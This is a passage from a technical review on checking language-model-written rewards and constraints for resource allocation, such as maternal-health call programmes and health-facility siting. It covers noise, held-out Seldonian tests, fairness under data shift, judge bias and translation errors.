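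The analyst should also measure the shift in groups that were not named, for example with the earth mover's distance used by Verma and colleagues. Xiong and Tambe plot how the calls divide among all the groups under each preference, which is good practice. Separate totals for income, education and age can still hide what happens to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Three yes-or-no features give only eight combinations to check, but ten give 1,024, many of which will contain too few mothers for a reliable figure. Staff therefore have to decide beforehand which combinations they care about.

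### How much of a difference is noise?

Two rounds in Xiong and Tambe's log happened to use identical bonuses, so the differences between their results are noise. Coverage of older mothers differed by 0.7 percentage points, and total utility, which was about 8,500, differed by 14.2. Differences smaller than these are not evidence that one set of bonuses is better than another.

The true noise is probably larger, since one pair of runs gives a poor estimate of it. If two such runs typically differ by about 50, as the earlier rough calculation suggests, about one pair in five would show a gap of 14 or less by chance.

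Averaging repeated runs solves this problem, because the noise falls with the square root of the number of runs. Averaging 50 runs for each set of bonuses would reduce a typical difference of 50 to about 7. Using the same random draws for both policies would take less computation, since a mother who would have listened anyway then does so in both simulations. Two identical sets of bonuses should then give identical results, and any difference between them would indicate a bug.

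### Rewards for a policy that is still learning

A Whittle index solver plans from estimated probabilities and needs no training, whereas the Decision-Language Model and FairMarket-RL train a policy by trial and error. A poorly trained policy can make a comparison of rewards misleading. If an agent never reaches the situations where two rewards differ, its behavior can't show which reward is better.

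Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, study when such comparisons become reliable. Their main task is opening a cabinet with a simulated robot arm. They pause training at a checkpoint, copy the policy and the rest of the learner's state, and briefly train one copy on each of three candidate rewards. They then evaluate all the copies with the same success measure. Because the copies start from the same point, earlier luck doesn't affect the comparison. They repeat each comparison and count it as informative if the same reward wins at least 75% of the time and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead is above 0.01.

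The table shows the results for three hand-designed rewards, with copies trained for 50, 100, 200 or 400 updates.

| Checkpoint | Training lengths with an informative result | Winning reward |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | – |
| 1,000 | 200 and 400 | A |
| 1,500 | 50, 100 and 400 | B at 50 and 100, A at 400 |
| 2,000 | None | – |

Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings are unreliable at low competence and become informative later. The first row supports this conclusion, but the other rows fit it less well. At checkpoint 1,500, short and long tests both meet the reliability criterion but rank different rewards first. At checkpoint 2,000, when the policy has had the most training, no test meets the criterion. A reliable short test can therefore identify the reward that helps most over the next few updates, which may not be the best one for longer training.

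They also tried starting with an easier reward and switching to one closer to the real task after a fixed warm-up. Over eight runs with the hand-designed rewards, average peak success rose from 0.215 to 0.389, but runs varied so much that chance could explain the difference (p = 0.305). With two pools of rewards written by language models, the same schedule raised peak success from 0.145 to 0.207 and from 0.211 to 0.639. The right schedule evidently depends on the candidate rewards. Part of the advantage may also come from the extra computation the checks require, because training directly on the task reward for the equivalent extra time reached a peak of 0.339. By the end of that training, however, success had fallen to 0.019, compared with 0.163 with the switch.

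Before choosing between two model-written rewards for an allocation problem, an engineer should train the policy for each reward for longer and from several random starts. If the winner changes, the comparison is inconclusive.

### Testing on data nobody has used

All the checks so far can succeed in a simulator whose probabilities are wrong. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), describe a way to test a policy against real records before using it. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with g ≤ 0 meaning acceptable, and a tolerated probability of error δ. If D is the available data and a(D) the policy that the algorithm returns, the algorithm must satisfy

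Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a fictional character. A typical one works in three steps.

1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to calculate a cautious bound on g. If the bound is acceptable, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

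The two parts have to be separate because a policy chosen for its good results on certain records will look better on those records than it is.

Suppose a programme requires that at least half of the low-income mothers it calls listen the following week, and accepts a 5% risk of error. In the held-out records the figure is 56%. For n independent records, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Thomas and colleagues use, allows the program to subtract

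√( ln(1/0.05) / (2n) )

and treat the result as a lower bound. With 200 records the bound is 47%, so the policy fails even though the observed figure is above the limit. With 1,000 records the bound is 52%, and it passes. A real test would need more data than this, because the records come from the old policy. The program has to give more weight to cases in which the new policy would have made the same decision, and this makes the estimate less certain.

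Thomas and colleagues simulated a person with type 1 diabetes and used a policy to set the insulin dose before each meal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised it. The algorithm chose whichever policy looked best in limited data, and that policy's estimated performance may have been high partly by luck. The Seldonian version never proposed a harmful change in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. This is evidence that a penalty in a reward doesn't guarantee the behaviour it is meant to encourage.

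Fairness can also serve as the measure g. Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades too high for men and too low for women, while the Seldonian method kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 of each other with about 95% probability. Their framework does not protect against harms the user never thought of. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same division of data to training language models, with the expected harmfulness of their answers as g.

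An organisation could use VORTEX to propose a policy and then accept or reject it with a held-out test, but the test can't repair a bad policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) makes a similar point about Seldonian algorithms, which can certify the solutions they return but can't regulate one that another algorithm has already trained.

The test also becomes less reliable if the loop runs it every round and stops at the first pass. If each test has a 5% risk of passing an unacceptable policy and the tests are independent, testing 20 such policies has up to a 64% chance of producing at least one false pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). Testing only the final policy, or dividing the 5% among all planned tests, keeps the overall risk to at most 5%.

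### Repeating the checks when the data change

A successful test applies only to people like those in the test data. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on US income data from 2014. On 2018 data, the classifier can predict less accurately and treat different groups less equally.

Coverage shares are especially vulnerable to changes in the population. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that demographic parity, which requires equal rates of selection across groups, can fail after such a change even if the decision rule stays the same. Suppose a programme calls 50% of mothers who aren't engaging and 10% of those who are, whatever their income. If 60% of each income group isn't engaging, both groups have a 34% chance of a call. If the share not engaging later rises to 80% among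 low-income mothers, their chance rises to 42% while the other group's stays at 34%. The manager may welcome this difference, even though nobody chose it.

Some changes are predictable enough to include in the test. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a method by Giguere and colleagues that calculates the cautious bound for the new population instead of the old one. It requires the size of each group in the new population, or a range for it. A programme expanding into a new district could get these figures from a census. However, the method assumes that only the proportions of the groups change, and mothers in the new district may also respond differently to calls.

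Field pilots are the most direct check. A programme can count the calls to each group exactly, but a small loss of engagement is much harder to detect. Suppose 60% of mothers normally listen and a new policy reduces this by 1%, to 59.4%. By a standard calculation, a trial with one week's record per mother would need about 105,000 mothers in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. ARMMAN's 2021 trial had 23,003 mothers in total. More weeks of data would reduce the number needed, but organisations will mostly have to rely on simulation to detect losses of the size reported for VORTEX.

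### Why the training judge can't grade the result

FairMarket-RL used the same language model to reward fairness during training and to report it afterwards. This can inflate the reported fairness, partly because picking the policy with the highest grade favours policies the judge overrates. Suppose a judge grades 20 candidate policies from 1 to 5, all of them truly deserve 3.5, and the judge's errors are typically about 0.3. The highest grade will average about 4.1, because it has the largest upward error. If the judge's errors are consistent, it will give that policy about 4.1 again, whereas a judge with unrelated errors would give it about 3.5. Training makes the problem worse than selection alone, because the policy can change in whatever way the judge overrates.

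Ma and colleagues' racing experiments show that a reward-design loop can go wrong without outside judgement. In one version, a person watched the best driver from each round and wrote comments for the language model that designed the rewards. In another, a language model wrote the comments. The final drivers met the limits on collisions and time off the track in 10 out of 10 runs with human comments, but in only 3 out of 10 without them.

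In both versions a model also picked the best driver of each round. When the researchers checked such choices, the model's picks matched people's picks 74% of the time, almost as often as people's picks matched one another's (79%). The fully automated version still exceeded the limits. The researchers could see this because they measured collisions and time off the track directly instead of asking a model how sporting the drivers had been.

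Replacing the judge with a different language model is only a partial solution, because the two models may have learned the same mistakes. Counts of calls and listening, and ratings from people who took no part in the loop, are safer checks. Similarly, if the manager has commented on ten rounds of proposals, her approval of the last one is weaker evidence than approval from a colleague who sees it for the first time.

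### An order for the checks

The cheap checks should come first, and each can save an organisation from wasting a more expensive one.

1. The manager ranks about a dozen complete plans before she sees any proposed reward.
2. An analyst computes the coefficient for the reward and reads the pairs on which it disagrees with the manager. If no size of bonus scores well, the reward needs a different form.
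3. The analyst sweeps the size of the bonus, repeats the runs to measure noise, and compares the results with a constrained optimum. For a policy that learns by trial and error, she also checks that longer training doesn't change the winner.
4. The manager picks a point on the curve after looking at the groups she didn't mention.
5. She writes down what the policy has to achieve, as a measure, a limit and a tolerated risk of error.
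6. A program tests the chosen policy once on held-out records. If it fails, the organisation keeps its old policy.
7. The organisation runs a pilot, and someone who took no part in the earlier steps judges it. Steps 3 to 6 start again when the population, the estimated probabilities or the reward changes, with fresh records for the test.

Step 5 requires a measurable definition of the preference, because a held-out test needs a number that separates success from failure. Before that step, someone has to define the groups, such as which incomes count as low, but the manager can express the preference itself by ranking plans and pointing to a curve. The definition can be simple. Thomas and colleagues let the user mark each outcome as undesirable or not, so a manager could mark a set of weekly lists as acceptable or unacceptable and require that at least 90% be acceptable. She will also find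 it easier to choose a limit at this stage than when she first asked for "somewhat more", because she has seen how each level of coverage affects the rest of the programme.

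## Would it be better to have the model write the constraint?

A held-out test needs a measure and a limit, so someone has to write them eventually. A language model could write them at the start, and a constrained solver could enforce them. In the small case with 100 calls, the request for somewhat more calls to group L might become "at least 30 calls to L", and the solver would return the best plan with 30. Nobody would have to tune a bonus, and the jump at 0.1 would no longer matter. But the language model would have chosen the number 30, and the solver would treat it as binding.

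### Cost functions checked against examples

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write constraints for simulated robots. Each constraint is a cost function that marks a state as unsafe (1) or safe (0), and the robot should keep its total cost at zero. The paper's system, PROCO, learns from recordings that contain almost no unsafe states. That is too few to learn the cost function from, so the language model writes it from a description in words.

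1. The language model receives the task, the constraint and an instruction to be stricter than the constraint requires. It writes the cost function as code.
2. A program runs the code on a small set of unsafe states, 100 in the tests. The code must flag all of them.
3. The program runs the code on the safe recordings. The share it flags must fall within a set range, so that the function is cautious without ruling out most behaviour.
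4. If either check fails, the program describes the failure to the language model, which tries again.

The extra strictness helps with states that are safe now but lead inevitably to a violation, such as a robot moving too fast to stop before a wall. PROCO finds these states by simulating a few steps ahead with a learned model of the robot's movements. The simulation becomes less accurate with every step, and a wider danger zone lets PROCO find them in fewer steps.

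Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 tasks. Rewards are on a scale set by the lowest and highest totals in the recordings.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks, alone | Safe tasks, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

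The robots became much safer, partly because they achieved much less. A robot also counted as safe if it averaged up to ten unsafe steps per run, although the stated aim was none. Safety got worse when Xue and colleagues removed either the instruction to be strict or the checks in steps 2 to 4. The results were also less safe with DeepSeek R1 than with Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's o4-mini.

A calling programme could also use the two-sided check. Suppose the manager looks at six plans for the small case, rejecting those with 0, 5 and 10 calls to L and accepting those with 25, 30 and 40. A model-written minimum passes both checks if it is between 11 and 25 calls. Any minimum in that range would lower base utility by between 1.1 and 2.5 out of 50, so the check has already ruled out the worst misreadings. Checking a few more plans would narrow the range.

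PROCO feeds the code's failures back to the language model, so passing the check is weaker evidence than it may seem. If code flags 100 out of 100 unsafe examples, one can normally be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3% of similar cases, but only if those examples had no part in writing the code. If no candidate passes after the maximum number of attempts, PROCO uses the best one it has, but an organisation would do better to keep its old policy.

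### Rules that need a memory

Requests about order or timing need a different kind of constraint. They can be written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A program can turn each formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks progress through a rule as events occur. A reward machine is a similar device that gives rewards as it moves between states. For the rule that no mother should go three months without a call, the automaton would count the weeks since her last call.

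*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a learning algorithm can use such rules, which engineers write by hand. The automaton runs alongside the simulation and flags each violation. An adjustable Lagrange multiplier turns these violations into a penalty that grows while the policy exceeds the limit on violations. But the paper's theorem shows only that training settles near a stationary point, which may not meet that limit. In one test, a simulated robot crossed coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". The two versions with rules hit walls in 4.3% and 4.7% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the same algorithm without them. Those differences are within the noise, and wall collisions don't show whether the robot obeyed the colour rules.

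*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate instructions such as "Do not pass through plants and printers" into executable rules, which a monitor checks while a simulated office robot moves. If someone installs a printer, the user can add it to the instruction, and the robot keeps the routes it has already learned. Yao and colleagues report better compliance with constraints in this office and in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Prohibitions like the one on plants and printers are good candidates for translation because they leave little to interpret.

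Some rules are impossible to keep, and a constrained solver would report this, as it would with conflicting quotas. For example, ARMMAN's health workers could make about 13,000 calls in three months, but about 20,000 women enrolled in one month, so no plan could have given every mother a call each quarter.

### How often the translation fails

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, measured how well language models handle such sentences. They took 200 standard planning problems, in which a robot arm rearranges blocks or an agent looks for a coin in a house, and added a hand-written constraint to each, such as "You must visit the corridor before the pantry." The language model either wrote the plan itself or described the problem in a formal language for a conventional planner to solve.

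The extra sentence often halved the success rate. A revised version of the paper includes newer models. The table gives the percentage of block problems solved correctly when the model wrote PDDL, a widely used planning language. For the last column, the model first described the problem without the constraint, then edited its description, and had up to three attempts to fix errors that the planner reported.

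| Model | No constraint | With constraint | With constraint, edited and revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97 | 60 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 40 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 65 | 39 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 11 | 30 |

The last column is the most relevant to an organisation that already has a working solver and needs only one more rule. Even there, Gemini-3-Flash lost 21 percentage points. It is no longer among the strongest models, so the current failure rate is probably lower. A minimum number of calls is also easier to write than a rule about the order of rooms, because the room rule requires the model to invent a variable that records whether the agent has visited the corridor.

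Real data could also be harder because a programme's database may well have columns with meaningless names. When Huang and colleagues replaced the names of objects and actions with labels such as "object1" and "action3", adding a constraint cut the success of formal translations by two thirds or more.

The kind of error matters as much as the rate. A planner reports syntax errors, and the model can usually fix them. Most of the errors left after revision were in the meaning, such as a missing condition. With these, the planner runs normally and returns a plan that breaks the rule. Huang and colleagues could detect these errors because they had written a correct version of every problem. A manager won't have that, and the nearest substitute is a set of examples she has accepted and rejected, as in PROCO's check.

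### Advice with a guaranteed share of coverage

Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, present LEG, a system in which the language model proposes an allocation directly instead of turning the request into a reward or a constraint. An algorithm limits how much of the original objective the proposal can sacrifice. The team includes both researchers who wrote VORTEX, and the paper describes having to construct a numerical reward for every piece of advice as a practical bottleneck.

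Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading some of its health posts to offer services such as care during childbirth. The objective is coverage, the number of people within two hours' walk of a suitable facility. A greedy algorithm picks one site at a time, always the one that adds the most people. Nearby sites serve many of the same people, so a site adds fewer people when others are already in place. For objectives with this property, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

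The language model reads the greedy plan together with advice from experts, and proposes how many facilities each district should get. A modified greedy algorithm then picks the sites. At each step it compares the best site anywhere with the best site in a district that still has places left under the proposal. For roughly the first fraction α of the sites, it follows the proposal only if the proposed site adds at least β times as many people as the best one. After that it always follows the proposal. Trabelsi and colleagues prove that

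coverage ≥ (1 − e^(−αβ)) × best possible coverage,

however bad the advice is. With β = 1, the guarantee is 63% at α = 1, 39% at α = 0.5 and nothing at α = 0. They prove the same guarantee for budgets that arrive year by year.

This approach also avoids the jump in the small case, because the language model proposes a number of calls for each group instead of a bonus. Suppose it proposes 70 calls to H and 30 to L, with α = 1 and β = 0.75. A call to L gains 0.4, which is more than 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so the algorithm accepts all 30. Because calls to different people don't overlap, a stronger guarantee holds here, and the plan keeps at least αβ, or 75%, of the best utility. If the model mistakenly proposed all 100 calls for L, the plan would still earn 40 out of 50. But the choice of β matters, because at 0.9 no call to L would pass and the algorithm would ignore the request.

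The tests used real population data from the Afar, Somali and Benishangul-Gumuz regions, but no advice from real experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 20 sentences of advice on behalf of four imaginary experts, including deliberate contradictions. It also wrote the function that scored how well each plan followed the advice. A smaller Gemini model proposed the plans. Its plans scored higher when it received feedback in words instead of numbers, but their coverage was slightly lower.

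This main comparison set α to 0, where the guarantee is zero, so the report that every plan met it is uninformative. A second experiment is more useful because it shows that as α rose, coverage generally increased and agreement with the advice fell, so planners could use α to balance the two. Trabelsi and colleagues argue that the extra knowledge human experts contribute justifies the lost coverage, but this has yet to be tested with such experts.

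### Formal fairness without retraining

If staff can define fairness as a formula, the language model has nothing to translate. Kumar and Yeoh's incentives-based framework, for example, adds a fairness formula to the values a solver has already calculated. Suppose one mother has received a total benefit of 10 and another has received 2, and a call would add 1.2 for the first or 1.0 for the second. If the fairness formula uses the logarithm of each total, calling the first mother improves fairness by ln(11.2/10) = 0.11, and calling the second improves it by ln(3/2) = 0.41. With a weight of β on fairness and 1 − β on benefit, the second mother gets the call once β exceeds about 0.41, without anyone having to name a disadvantaged group.

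Considering people one at a time misses how giving up a resource can improve fairness. Kumar and Yeoh add a correction that lowers a person's score for a resource if others who could use it would improve fairness more. They tested it with four agents who share one job for 100 steps. The holder earns 1 per step, but each handover takes a step in which nobody earns anything. An agent who never gives up the job earns 100 and the others nothing, while constant turn-taking produces only 50 in total. In the best fair solution, the agents take long turns and each earns 24. With suitable settings, the method came close to this.

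Kumar and Yeoh say it did so without information about the time horizon. But they chose the settings by comparing the results of many combinations over all 100 steps, so the horizon influenced the choice indirectly.

They also tested the method on more realistic problems. In a simulation of 1,000 shared vehicles in Manhattan, they compared it with an earlier method designed for ride-sharing. At high fairness weights, one version of the earlier method made drivers' workloads less equal than making no adjustment, while the new method remained stable. In data on homelessness prevention, they grouped households by each of 38 features in turn. For 90% of the features, inequality between groups in the risk of becoming homeless again, measured by the Gini coefficient, fell by 60%. The Gini coefficient can also fall because the better-off groups have become worse off, so the total risk has to be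 checked too.

Two theorems support the method. The first shows that, for four common fairness formulas, the sum of the individual fairness gains is never larger than the joint gain if the solver's values are accurate and nobody loses. The second shows that raising β never lowers this sum in a given round, but it doesn't cover the correction for giving things up. Neither theorem shows that a larger β makes a whole programme fairer.

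Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adjust a finished policy in a similar way. They use a generalised Gini welfare function, which ranks the groups from worst-off to best-off and gives the most weight to the worst-off. A small neural network learns from recorded runs how much each action would improve welfare, given the totals so far. If π(a) is the old policy's probability of action a and Q(a) the estimated welfare value, the new probability is proportional to

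π(a) × exp(Q(a)/τ),

where a smaller τ gives fairness more influence. The old policy itself stays unchanged. The method requires a reward that can be split by group, which ARMMAN's can, since it counts each mother's listening separately.

Multiplying probabilities keeps the new policy close to the old one, which is both an advantage and a limitation. Suppose the old policy chooses a fair action 20% of the time, and exp(Q/τ) is 7.4 times as large for that action as for the alternative. The new policy then chooses it 65% of the time. If the old policy chose it only 1% of the time, the new policy would choose it 7% of the time. A solver that returns only a list gives everyone not on the list a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied, so the method would have to work with the solver's underlying scores.

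The results fit this pattern. In a conservation problem with sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted policies protected the scarcer species better than policies trained for fairness from the start, and total reward remained competitive. In a farming problem with four crops, the standard algorithm PPO earned 700 in total but only 0.01 from its worst crop. Adjustment raised these to 804 and 0.03, so the worst crop still earned almost nothing. The old policy may have harvested that crop so rarely that the recorded runs contained too little information about it for an adjustment to help. PPO trained for fairness earned 483 in total and 52 from its worst crop, but two other algorithms failed on the worst crop even when trained for fairness.

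Siddique and colleagues argue for applying the welfare function to each group's average outcome, but their main theorem is about average welfare across runs. If a programme draws lots between two lists that each leave out one group, the groups' average outcomes can look fair even though every run leaves a group out. Average welfare is arguably the better goal for a programme that runs only once.

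### Putting the constraint on the reward

A constraint can also apply to the reward itself. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) constrains the rewards used to train language models, which a program learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. One version of the constraint requires the learned reward's average confidence in people's rankings to be nearly equal across demographic groups. Lagrange multipliers enforce it during training.

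They prove that the remaining gap on new data stays within the chosen tolerance plus a slack. More computation reduces part of the slack, and more data from the smallest group reduces the rest. A second theorem extends the result to the policy. If two language models start from the same point and receive the same further training, the one trained with the constrained reward is at least as fair as the other, up to the slack. In tests on three small models, the constraint reduced stereotyping. The bias score of Google's Gemma-2-2B on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, with almost no change in accuracy.

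The second theorem only compares the two models, and both could still be quite unfair. It also doesn't apply to a solver that ranks people. Suppose half of group H would earn a reward of 0.9 from a call and half 0.1, while everyone in group L would earn 0.5. The two groups have the same average reward, but if the programme has 50 calls, all of them go to H. An allocation programme therefore needs to constrain the calls or their results.

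### When the translation is wrong

A solver enforces a constraint exactly, even if the constraint is wrong. In the version of the small case where gains vary within groups, if the manager requests nothing, L gets 25 calls and base utility is 51.25. Suppose the manager wants about 30 calls for L, but the language model writes a minimum of 90. The solver then makes 90 calls to L, and base utility falls to 42.8, a loss of 16%. If the model writes an oversized bonus and code clips it to 0.1, L gets 50 calls and base utility falls only to 50.

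But the group meant to benefit can lose all its calls even when the loss of base utility is small. If the model gives the bonus of 0.1 to H by mistake, base utility again falls by 1.25, while L's calls drop from 25 to zero. A constraint for the wrong group could do less harm here, because "at least 30 calls to H" is already true and the solver would return the same list as before.

An organisation can protect itself against extreme constraints by also requiring, for example, that base utility stay above 95% of its old value. No plan satisfies both this requirement and the mistaken minimum of 90 calls, so the solver reports a conflict and someone rereads the rule. With the intended minimum of 30 calls, a plan can easily satisfy both.

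| Approach | Who defines the goal | What is guaranteed | If the definition is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added reward | The language model sets the bonuses | A ceiling on lost base utility, if code limits the bonuses | Calls may move the wrong way, within that ceiling |
| Model-written constraint | The language model writes the measure and the limit | An exact solver meets the written limit or reports that it can't | The solver enforces the mistake |
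| Advice to a guided algorithm | The language model proposes a number for each district or group | A chosen share of the best coverage | The plan is poor, but coverage stays above that share |
| Fairness formula added to a solver's values | Staff choose the formula and its weight | A larger weight never lowers the estimated fairness gain in a round | Every decision follows the wrong formula, which staff can read |
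| Adjusted policy | Staff choose the welfare function | No minimum level of fairness | The policy stays close to the old one if the adjustment is weak |

Model-written constraints suit prohibitions and stated quotas, such as "no second call within twelve weeks" or "at least 200 calls to rural mothers". A person can check the constraint against the manager's request, and the solver doesn't need a weight for how much the request matters. They work poorly for vague requests such as "somewhat more", unless the manager has examples to check the threshold against.

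The guided algorithm is better when advice about places or groups is detailed, partly contradictory and hard to score, as long as the main objective, such as coverage, can be built up one choice at a time. Fairness formulas fit requests that don't name a group, such as "nobody should fall far behind". Kumar and Yeoh's method needs a value for each person and action. An adjusted policy can start from a frozen one if the frozen policy's actions have probabilities or scores.

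An added reward is still reasonable for a loose preference about a named group, when gains vary enough for the calls to shift gradually and the manager can check the results before anyone acts on them. Many real requests combine several kinds of wish. For example, "Never call before eight in the morning, and favour low-income mothers a little" is best split into a constraint for the first half and a small bonus for the second.
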